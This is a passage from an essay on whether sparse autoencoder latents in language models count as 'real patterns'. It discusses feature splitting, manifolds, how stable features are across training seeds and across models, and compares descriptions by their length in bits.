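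Other latents in large dictionaries resembled several small-dictionary latents at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this might arise using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active at a time.

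"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are combinations of other features by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used four on average to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein was a combination of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words starting with a capital E. A language model shown the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

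Decomposing "Einstein" into "scientist", "German" and "famous" doesn't show that it is redundant, because the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Storing all 49,152 directions takes 302 million bits at 8 bits per number. If their numbers roughly follow a bell curve, the meta-latents shorten the record of each direction by about 448 bits, but it takes 72 bits to record which four apply and how strongly. That saves 18.5 million bits across the dictionary. Storing the meta-latents' own directions takes 14.2 million bits, which leaves a saving of about 1.4%. The decomposition helps people to understand the latents, but it hardly compresses the dictionary, presumably because much of what is specific to Einstein lies in the other 45%.

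### A network that draws animals

A dictionary might also list combinations of a few underlying attributes. In a thought experiment from an online discussion of sparse autoencoders, a network draws whichever animal the user asks for. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws the animal from those numbers. No part of the second half is specific to giraffes. Setting the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn would produce a drawing of one, even if the training data had contained no unicorns.

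An autoencoder trained on the second half would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe". If a typical animal has fifty attributes with strengths around 1, the sparsity penalty applies to a total strength of about 50 when each attribute has its own latent, but to only √50, about 7, when a single latent represents the animal.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of animal, the layer has 1,000 neurons, and all animals of the same kind, such as giraffes, have the same fifty attribute values. The dictionary of animals needs 1,000 directions of 1,000 numbers each, or 1,000,000 numbers. The fifty attribute directions take 50,000 numbers, and a table of each kind's values takes another 50,000, for a total of 100,000. Both descriptions use ten bits per vector to name the animal, and both reconstruct the vector exactly.

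The giraffe direction is redundant for the activations, because it can be computed from the attributes and one row of the table. The category is not redundant, because storing its row saves bits. At 8 bits per number, recording the fifty values separately takes 400 bits for each giraffe. The row also takes 400 bits, but with it each giraffe takes only ten more, for its name, so the row reduces the total from the second giraffe on. Real giraffes would differ from each other, but if their attributes varied a quarter as much as those of animals in general, the name would still save about 90 bits per giraffe, and the row would reduce the total from the fifth giraffe on.

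For the later computation, "giraffe" is redundant, because the fifty values are enough to work out the drawing. The name alone doesn't help work out the drawing of a unicorn, or of an animal halfway between a giraffe and a horse. "Giraffe" would not be redundant if the network also drew a savannah behind every giraffe. Some later layer would then have to recognise giraffes from the fifty values, and the shortest account of when a savannah appears would mention giraffes.

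A language model may be less vulnerable to this problem than the drawing network. It handles many kinds of text, usually one or a few at a time, and probably has different attributes for each. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of text, each with fifty attributes and a thousand possible objects. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has room for all 5,000 attributes but not for all 100,000 objects, so it may learn the attributes despite the sparsity penalty. Larger dictionaries are more at risk because they have room to list the objects.

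### Curves

Days, dates, colours and temperatures vary along a scale or around a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for such concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B lie on smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. An autoencoder can cover a manifold with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it. Goodfire, the company where much of the research took place, gives an example in its own account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, of a latent for cold weather at one end of a temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

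When latents lie along a curve, they should be compared with a description of the curve itself. For example, 24 latents might be spaced evenly around a circle in a layer of 512 neurons. Recording which latent is nearest takes 4.6 bits. Two directions and an angle describe the same circle, and recording the angle to the nearest twenty-fourth of a turn also takes 4.6 bits, with the same error. But this description needs only two directions instead of 24, which saves about 90,000 bits at 8 bits per number, so the latents are redundant as a group.

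Real dictionaries are messier. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens and measured how well the best few latents could rebuild each manifold. Accuracy kept rising well past the number of latents the manifold's dimensions would require, so no compact group was enough to rebuild it. But not all the latents were plain tiles. On the manifold for years, most dictionaries had latents that fired on years with the same last digit, and others that fired on years in the same decade. Ten latents for digits and ten for decades can cover a century, so some of these latents may capture a regularity that isn't apparent from the curve alone.

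The type of autoencoder also affects where one tile ends and the next begins. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that a latent with a ReLU encoder can fire only on one side of a flat boundary, while a latent that fires only when it is among the k strongest does so in a region shaped by its angle to the other latents. Each type suits concepts with a different layout. If the boundary between "cold" and "mild" moves when a researcher changes the encoder, it is probably not a boundary in the network.

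To show that the curves matter to the network, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average position of one value to that of another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with an unconnected direction for each day might respond just as smoothly if one direction were gradually replaced by the other. Moving from Monday to Friday would give stronger evidence if Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday became likely in turn.

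Testing a feature against a curve requires finding the curve first. Similar decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents belong to the same curve, because latents on different parts of it can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for pairs of latents that fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates and links with other latents would explain. Groups formed from these pairs recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

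Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined how many latents one curve might take up. When they trained autoencoders on points on a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold. The dictionary represented only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents must have gone to that one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly the loss stops falling as more latents tile the manifold. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real networks resemble.

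### Single latents and whole dictionaries

These rivals all raise the same problem for the formal definition. Suñé and Martínez call a pattern dispensable only if a single simpler pattern makes it so. The giraffe direction takes 1,000 numbers, while the attributes with their table take 100,000. A "Wednesday" latent needs one direction, while the circle needs two. "Blue square" is one latent, and its rival is a pair of latents. In every case the rival is larger than the latent, so the latent passes for the same reason that fragments of a real pattern pass. It would still pass if there were many more descriptions that were better but larger.

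Describing the animals by their attributes takes fewer numbers only because 1,000 animals share the attribute directions. Giraffe's share of those directions is 50 numbers and its row in the table is another 50, for a total of 100, compared with 1,000 for a direction of its own. An alternative that describes a group of features therefore has to be compared with the whole group.

However, applying the formal definition to whole dictionaries isn't enough. A short program can generate the list of animal directions from the attributes and the table, so the list's Kolmogorov complexity is also at most about 100,000 numbers, and neither description is clearly simpler. The practical test has to compare the descriptions' lengths as written, in an encoding the researcher chose beforehand. It should also include animals that neither description already includes, because adding a new animal takes 1,000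 numbers in the list but only 50 with the attributes.

I can make a rough comparison of this kind from the figures that Leask and colleagues report for their GPT-2 dictionaries. Each vector has 768 numbers. I count 8 bits for each active latent's strength, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are spread evenly over the 768 numbers. I measure all savings relative to the smallest dictionary.

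| Latents in dictionary | Active per vector | Squared error | Bits to record active latents | Bits saved on errors | Net saving per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 484 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 658 | 202 | 28 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 722 | 284 | 46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 828 | 449 | 105 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 899 | 482 | 67 |

The dictionary with 49,152 latents gives the shortest description. Its extra directions take about 297 million bits to store, so its description becomes shorter than the smallest dictionary's after 2.8 million vectors. Doubling its size improves the reconstruction but makes the description longer. This ranking is fragile, because if the errors were concentrated in about half as many dimensions, the savings on errors would halve and the smallest dictionary would give the shortest description. Still, the calculation can show that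 a dictionary is too large, which reconstruction error alone would not have shown here.

Comparing whole dictionaries can miss a useless latent in a good dictionary, like the noise in Suñé and Martínez's padded string. After choosing the better dictionary, a researcher should remove each latent in turn, let the others adjust, and see whether the description gets longer. Any latent found redundant has to stay out while the rest are tested. If the dictionary contains the Korean latent twice, each copy is redundant given the other, but deleting both would lose Korean altogether.

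Comparing dictionaries to find the best one need not conflict with Dennett's view that Jones and Brown can each find a real pattern in the same dots. If two dictionaries come out about equal, neither makes the other redundant, and latents from both can count as real. A dictionary that loses the comparison can still contain something real. For example, the list of animals lost to the attributes, but the giraffe category remained as a row in a table.

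### The activations as a rival

The full activation vector seems to make every feature redundant. Anyone who has the vector can compute every latent from it, so no latent adds anything to it. The repaired definition avoids this conclusion only because a record of the vectors is far longer than a record of a latent, which doesn't explain why anybody should mention features at all. The same worry applies to viruses, since biochemists can probably explain everything a virus does in terms of its molecules.

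Franklin and Robertson answer by reversing the question. Instead of asking whether the virus adds anything to the molecules, they ask whether the molecular details still matter once we know about the virus. Their everyday example is a kettle. The motion of the molecules affects whether the water boils. Given that the water is at 100°C, however, it makes no difference which molecule is moving in which way. The temperature "screens off" the molecular details. With A for the outcome, B for the higher-level fact and LLD for the lower-level description, they require that:

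1. P(A | LLD) > P(A) for the relevant lower-level states; and
2. P(A | B and LLD) ≈ P(A | B).

For a latent, A could be that the next token is Korean, B that the Korean latent fires, and LLD the whole activation vector. Given the vector, the rest of the network determines the probability of a Korean token, so the second condition says that this probability should be about the same for every vector on which the latent fires. Suppose it is 0.92 for half of them and 0.88 for the rest. Knowing the exact vector then saves only about 0.003 bits per prediction, so the latent screens off the vector's details.

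Ronge and colleagues found a latent that fires both on exposure to hazards and on the exposure of a photograph. Let A be the event that the next sentence mentions a camera. If A has probability 0.9 in the photographic cases and 0.1 in an equal number of hazard cases, the details add an average of 0.53 bits of information per prediction, so the latent doesn't screen them off. In a similar example from Franklin and Robertson, total cholesterol doesn't screen off the details in predicting heart disease, because the risk depends on whether the cholesterol is high or low density.

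On ordinary text, a latent could meet the second condition only because it occurs alongside whatever actually affects the output. A stricter test is to take two texts on which the latent has the same strength, swap the rest of their activation vectors, and see whether the probability of Korean stays the same.

Franklin and Robertson don't think screening off is sufficient for something to count as a further thing. The centre of mass of two stars orbiting each other screens off their separate paths when we calculate how the pair moves round a black hole. But Franklin and Robertson don't count the pair as a further thing, because it obeys the same law as each star. They require a higher-level thing to take part in relationships of a different type from those of its parts. A "blue square" latent fails this requirement if its effect on the output is just the effect of "blue" plus the effect of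 "square". An "Einstein" latent would meet it if its direction made "relativity" likely and no mixture of "scientist", "German" and "famous" did.

The same requirement helps with feature splitting. If tobacco mosaic virus turned out to have subtypes that each caused their own kind of mottling, Franklin and Robertson would no longer count the virus as something in addition to its subtypes. Similarly, if the network treats Korean news and Korean chat very differently, a broad latent for Korean adds nothing to the two narrow latents for news and chat. But if the network treats them alike, the broad latent screens off the difference between them and is the better candidate for a real pattern.

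Screening off depends on the outcome chosen. In the drawing network, the name "giraffe" doesn't screen off the fifty attribute values from the drawing, because two giraffes with different necks give different drawings, but it does screen them off from the savannah in the background. The condition also holds only approximately. For example, a Korean latent may fire on the last word of a Korean quotation in an English article, where the next token is English. Franklin and Robertson leave each science to decide how close the approximation must be, and interpretability researchers don't yet seem to have agreed on a standard.

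## Features that appear in only one training run

Two sparse autoencoders with the same design, trained on the same activations in the same order, can still learn different dictionaries because they start from different random weights. A latent that appears in only one dictionary may be a real pattern that the other run missed, since Ladyman and Ross's definition sets no minimum number of training runs, and for Dennett a pattern can exist in data even if nobody ever finds it. The latent may also be one of many equally good ways to describe the same activations. Telling these cases apart requires a way to decide when two latents are the same.

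### Matching latents between seeds

Latents have no natural order, so the 500th latent in one dictionary has no connection to the 500th in another. Researchers usually match them by their decoder directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most studies count two latents as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Such a match almost never happens by chance, because in a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,000 random directions to a given one would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

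Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other, so two latents can share a match. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If one dictionary has separate latents for Korean news and Korean chat and the other has a single Korean latent, many-to-one matching may pair both narrow latents with it, while one-to-one matching leaves one of them with a poor match. In practice the choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

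The choice of summary statistic affects how consistent the features from different training runs appear. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average similarity of each latent to its nearest counterpart, the fraction of latents with a similarity above 0.7, and a stricter fraction that also requires the encoder weights to match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 and regard it as high consistency. But the average would also be 0.80 if two thirds of the latents had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, which would leave a third of the dictionary without a close counterpart.

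### How much the dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the strict fraction in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most latents had either a close partner or one that was barely related to them. Paulo and Belrose call latents of the second kind orphans.

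They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the latents in any one dictionary had no match in the other eight. That is roughly 11,000 latents per dictionary and about 100,000 across all nine, three times the total number of latents in one dictionary. The proportion fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

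Many orphans look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. The algorithm matched it with a latent that seemed to fire on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features the model uses. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that the list is incomplete, since any one dictionary leaves out interpretable latents that another includes. It gives less support to the idea that the included latents are merely useful, because the latents in an incomplete list can still be real.

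To measure how reliably individual latents reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a top-k rule that keeps only the 64 strongest latents for each activation vector. On average, a latent in one dictionary had a match in about 75% of the other 95. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

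Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of active latents in dictionaries of 8,192 latents for a layer of Pythia-70M. They trained with three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most latents had died, meaning they no longer fired at all, but even among those that still fired regularly, only about 16% were stable.

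These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2. A latent with an 80% chance of reappearing in any given run has a 64% chance of appearing in both of two runs, but almost no chance of appearing in 91 of 95.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability falls as the number of active latents rises. Counting bits suggests one reason. The table uses their figures for GPT-2 and the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of whole dictionaries. The last three columns compare each dictionary with the one that has 32 active latents.

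| Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable | Extra bits to record active latents | Extra bits saved on errors | Change in length per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 88.2% | 56% | 8% | 267 | 87 | +180 |
| 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% | 526 | 136 | +390 |
| 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% | 779 | 190 | +589 |

Each increase in the number of active latents improves the reconstruction but makes the description longer, and recording the strengths with 4 bits instead of 8 wouldn't change this. The top-k rule forces the autoencoder to use a fixed number of latents whether or not they all save bits. Some of the extra latents may therefore be active only to reach that number, and different seeds could use different ones. The table can't show that the unstable latents are the ones that save no bits, and 5% are unstable even with 32 active.

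The share of unstable latents also depends on the training method. In a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents, only 0.3% of the latents were unstable and 81% were stable, but the autoencoder explained 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for the top-k version with 64. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, explained as much variance as the top-80 version and had a third as many unstable latents, but they used 93 active latents. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main top-k setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

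Agreement between seeds can also come from the training setup rather than from the network. In the example with two neurons and three directions, the L1 penalty favoured a merged entry for two features that often occur together. Because the penalty is the same for every seed, all of them may produce the same merged latent even though the network has no merged feature. Shared starting weights can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google's Gemma Scope collection started all its dictionaries from the same seed, which probably explains some of the matches that other researchers had found between its layers. Archetypal autoencoders limit dictionary directions to combinations of points in the data, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to shared starting weights. All three of the main studies used the same order of training data for every seed, and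 Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

### What the unstable latents contribute

To find out how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable latents fire on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. Zeroing the unstable latents removed about 1.6 times as many activations but did little damage, while zeroing the stable ones did much more.

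A language model also described stable and unstable latents differently. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of its descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents fire on words that begin with "Tor" or "wr", while stable ones include a latent for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. A list of tokens could replace the firing rules of many unstable latents, so these latents are more likely to fail the redundancy test whether or not other seeds find them.

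Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The latents still got high scores for their labels, much as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but very few were stable. Stability therefore reflects something about what the trained network learned that the label scores don't measure.

Lim and colleagues asked whether a single run is enough to predict a latent's stability. The best single predictor was crowding, which is a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Firing frequency ordered such pairs correctly 61% of the time, and a combination of six measurements did so 87% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because they thought every seed would have to find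 an isolated direction, while different seeds could find different directions in a crowded region. One of their explanations for the result is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every run represents with many latents.

Crowding could also help a latent pass the 0.7 threshold by accident, because it has more candidates nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing where matched latents fired. The median correlation between the activation strengths of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Most matches in these dictionaries therefore respond to the same inputs.

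### Whether matched latents have the same effect

The network might respond differently to two latents even if they fire together. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a latent's contribution from one layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three setups, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when he paired latents with the wrong partners or matched them to a dictionary whose directions had stayed random.

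Part of the reason for the failures lies in how much two latents can differ before the later layers even run. Li gives a formula for the difference between their contributions to the layer, as a fraction of the squared size of the first:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree across inputs (1 is perfect agreement), and r is the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. If the two latents fire on exactly the same inputs with the same strengths, r and ρ are both 1. In that case, when c is 0.7, the difference is 0.6, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. Adjusting the second latent's overall strength can reduce the difference only to 0.51. Such an adjustment can bring the difference within the limit only if c is at least 0.87. When c is 0.95 and the overall strengths are equal, ρ must still be at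 least 0.92 for the difference to be within the limit.

A similarity above the usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two latents are related, but poor evidence that one can replace the other. In the setup where only 12% of pairs passed, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their decoder directions and their encoder weights had similarities above 0.7. Better-trained or sparser dictionaries might agree more, since that setup averaged 552 active latents per image patch and Li trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images.

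### Ten directions or one subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that latents are unstable because different seeds use different directions to describe the same region of activation space. In their dictionaries, they found the subspace (all the points reachable by combining a certain number of directions) that best fitted one seed's unstable latents. That subspace fitted other seeds' unstable latents almost as well.

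Suppose ten latents span a ten-dimensional subspace of a layer with 768 neurons. Specifying a direction of length one takes 767 numbers, because the length fixes the 768th, so specifying all ten directions takes 7,670. Specifying only the subspace takes fewer, because many sets of ten directions span it. Choosing one of those sets takes 10 × 9 = 90 numbers, because each direction has length one and lies in a ten-dimensional space. The subspace therefore takes 7,670 − 90 = 7,580 numbers.

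Now suppose the activations form a round cloud within the subspace, with no tendency to line up along any particular directions. Recording a vector's position then takes the same number of bits whichever set of axes we use. Once we know the subspace, the ten latents add nothing but take 90 more numbers to write down, or 720 bits at 8 bits each. Under Suñé and Martínez's rule, the set of ten is dispensable and the subspace is the real pattern. If a second seed's ten directions were random within the subspace, they would usually not match the first seed's latents, since the best cosine similarity would be about 0.5.

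As with the giraffe direction, the rule has to compare the subspace with the whole set, because a single latent is simpler than the subspace and passes the test as a fragment. But every other direction in the subspace passes in the same way, so passing gives no reason to think the network treats the latent's direction differently from the rest.

The result is different if the data are sparse in the ten directions. Suppose only one of the ten is active at a time. Identifying it takes 3.3 bits and recording its strength takes 8, while recording a position in the subspace takes ten numbers, or 80 bits. Using the ten directions saves about 69 bits per vector, which makes up for their extra 720 bits after 11 vectors. The result depends almost entirely on whether the data are sparser in one set of directions than in the others.

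Data can be sparser in one set of features than in others even when autoencoders trained with different seeds disagree, as a synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows. They made data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with eight present at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, while latents for the twenty had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. All twenty were in the data, but the autoencoders failed to find the set. It is not dispensable, because when one of the twenty is present, naming it takes 4.3 bits, while giving two coordinates in the plane takes 16.

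Real unstable latents also occupy a much larger space than the ten in the example. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, GPT-2's unstable latents fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would already contain about 65% of any direction's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is unavoidable. On average, about three of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents are active at once, and recording which three and how strongly takes about 53 bits. Recording a position in a 500-dimensional subspace takes 4,000 bits at 8 bits per number, so the subspace is a poor replacement for the latents unless we round the positions very coarsely.

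The argument works better for small groups of latents, such as those along one of the curves that Bhalla and colleagues found for dates and temperatures. But the usual matching may fail to reveal any instability there. Suppose two dictionaries each cover a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, with one set rotated by half a step. Every latent then has a match with a cosine similarity above 0.99, so all of them count as stable, although the two dictionaries divide the circle at different points.

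### Equal rivals

The unstable latents from two seeds can also be equally complex and carry the same information about the activations, with no simpler subspace that can replace either set. Both sets then count as real under the repaired definition, as do the random string and its copy with the digits swapped.

Suñé and Martínez say the definition is meant to capture the principle that we should accept only the patterns a full reconstruction requires. A reconstruction requires one of the two sets, A or B, but neither in particular, because the other will do. Read strictly, the principle therefore excludes both sets, while the definition accepts them. Accepting both is also awkward, since Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 dictionaries might supply 96 sets of real patterns, and a 97th run would supply another.

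An exact comparison doesn't solve the problem, because one set will almost always be a few bits shorter depending on how the numbers round. The longer set then counts as dispensable under the definition, for a reason unrelated to the network. It seems better to treat such small differences as ties and claim only what A and B have in common. A researcher could say that the layer contains structure that either set captures, without saying that any particular latent in A is a feature.

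Often the rivals won't be equal. A researcher can check by adding an orphan latent to the other seed's dictionary and seeing whether the description gets shorter. A latent that fires on 0.18% of vectors takes about 10.6 bits per activation to record where it fires and 8 more for its strength. Suppose its strength is 4 and the other dictionary already reconstructs half of its contribution, leaving an error of 2 along its direction. With the usual figures for the size of the errors, adding the latent saves 11.5 bits per activation, less than the 18.6 it takes to record, so the latent is redundant given the other dictionary. If the other dictionary leaves an error of 3, the latent saves 26 bits per activation. After about 830 activations, the net saving exceeds the bits needed to store the latent's direction, which means the other run missed something.

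### Realist and instrumentalist readings

A realist can say that the network has a definite set of features and that seeds disagree because autoencoders are imperfect. A theorem by Song and colleagues supports this view under ideal conditions. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary, and no two different sums of this kind give the same vector. Then, given enough suitable vectors, any other dictionary that meets the same conditions must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale. In their test on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time, top-k dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true one.

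Under the theorem, the number of vectors sufficient to determine a unique dictionary is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k directions from it. This is 940,800 for the artificial data, although 50,000 were enough in practice. For 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, it is about 2¹²⁰⁰, more than any dataset could contain. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, and Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries left about a tenth of the variance unexplained. The theorem shows that sparse data can determine a unique dictionary, but not that GPT-2's activations do.

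An instrumentalist regards a dictionary as a tool for summarising activations, and so would not be surprised that different runs produce different dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, takes this view of its own dictionaries, calling them different but equally valid decompositions. Matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Low similarity doesn't establish that the dictionaries are equally valid, because one of them might give a much shorter description than the others.

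According to Suñé and Martínez, Ladyman and Ross are instrumentalists about individual things, even chairs and electrons, but realists about what science describes. On that view, the important question is whether the structure a latent captures is there however a researcher divides it up, and it doesn't matter much whether the latent is an individual thing.

For the stable latents, the findings favour realism in this modest sense. If these latents were only convenient summaries that the training method tends to produce, we would expect many stable latents in dictionaries for a random GPT-2, but Gerasimov and colleagues found few. Li's passing pairs are stronger evidence, because two separately trained dictionaries contained latents whose removal changed the network's output in nearly the same way. Neither finding shows that stable latents are the simplest description available, since all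 the seeds might share the same bias.

The evidence about unstable latents is harder to interpret. If two seeds only used different directions for the same subspace, a combination of latents from one dictionary should reproduce a latent from the other. Li tested this by fitting, for each latent in the first dictionary, a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second. Each setup had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched pairs, and the fitted combination passed for at most 11 of them. This is evidence against treating the dictionaries as interchangeable, but not against a shared subspace. Each latent fires only above its threshold, so latents that span exactly the right subspace may still not be active on the inputs needed to reproduce another latent.

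Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries by pooling latents from several seeds and choosing the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionaries explained about as much variance as ordinary ones, which suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require a large share of seed-dependent latents. But during that training some latents moved towards directions that few seeds find, so such directions must help the reconstruction a little.

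Another of their experiments might distinguish the two readings if someone tried it on a real network. In the synthetic data, they took vectors on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the other latents' reconstruction. The remainders clustered around the twenty hidden features, and using the cluster centres as directions recovered many of those features much more accurately. They knew in advance that there were twenty features, whereas nobody knows the number for GPT-2. But if the same procedure gave the same clusters with dictionaries from different seeds, the unstable latents would be poor approximations to definite features. If it gave a round cloud each time, the subspace would be the better candidate for a real pattern.

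## Features found in only one model

A latent can reappear in every dictionary trained on one network, whatever the seed, and still have no counterpart in any other network. Suppose every dictionary for one language model contains a latent for praise of a certain government, and no dictionary for a second model contains anything like it. Ladyman and Ross require a real pattern to be a pattern in at least one body of data. The latent can therefore count as real, whatever the second model contains, if it shortens the record of the first model's activations and still does so on text that nobody has yet run through that model.

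### Narrow scope and triangulation

Scientists often accept patterns of limited scope. Ladyman argues that no theory so far, however good its predictions, holds in every domain and at every scale. A real pendulum follows the textbook equations only approximately and only for a while, and there was no chemistry in the very early universe because electrons could not stay bound to nuclei. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, notes that if a "special" science is one without universal scope, then almost all of physics is special, since physicists study stars, metals, plasmas and lasers. A feature found in only one network has a much smaller domain, but its scope is limited in the same way.

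Ladyman also holds that scientists' commitment to an object depends on triangulation, which means finding it through different kinds of measurement and in different domains. This seems to count against narrow features. For example, the last doubters about atoms, including Henri Poincaré, accepted them when very different processes gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Physicists concluded that cosmic rays were charged particles, not photons, because the Earth's magnetic field affected their intensity.

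A feature found in only one network can meet much of this condition, because triangulation requires several kinds of measurement, not several copies of the object. The Earth has only one moon, but we can detect it by its light and by the tides. Similarly, a researcher can measure a feature through the network's activations and through its outputs, and can do both on news, computer code and conversation.

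Ladyman distinguishes triangulation as a source of evidence from the idea that a real object shows up in more than one way. The second idea counts against a latent that appears in the activations but has no effect on anything the network does afterwards, because it shows up in only one way. Such a latent may satisfy Ladyman and Ross's two clauses, but there is little reason to call it a feature that the network uses.

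### One network or networks in general

The unobserved cases are new inputs to model A if the claim is that a feature is real in A, and other networks if the claim is that this kind of feature is real across models. Someone who has found the feature in two models therefore has a sample of two for the claim about models in general.

A kind of feature also can't be a direction, because decoder directions have 2,304 numbers for Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B, and even in two models of equal width, the axes needn't correspond. In Wallace's main example, chlorine gas, water and molten iron consist of different atoms, but the same equation describes how all three flow once we supply each one's viscosity and a few other quantities. A kind of feature could likewise consist of predictions about when the feature is present and how it affects the output, which hold for several models, together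 with a direction that researchers have to find separately for each model.

We can measure how much two models share by counting bits. Suppose a latent in model A and a latent in model B each fire on 1,000 of the same million tokens, with 800 tokens in common. Recording where B's latent fires takes about 11,400 bits on its own, but only about 3,470 given the record for A's latent, so the two latents share about 7,900 bits. Some of this may come from the text rather than the networks, since a short list of tokens might predict both latents, even in two untrained networks.

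### Matching dictionaries between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two language models and paired each latent in one model's dictionary with the latent in the other's whose activations were most correlated with its own. They then discarded pairs that fired on punctuation or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

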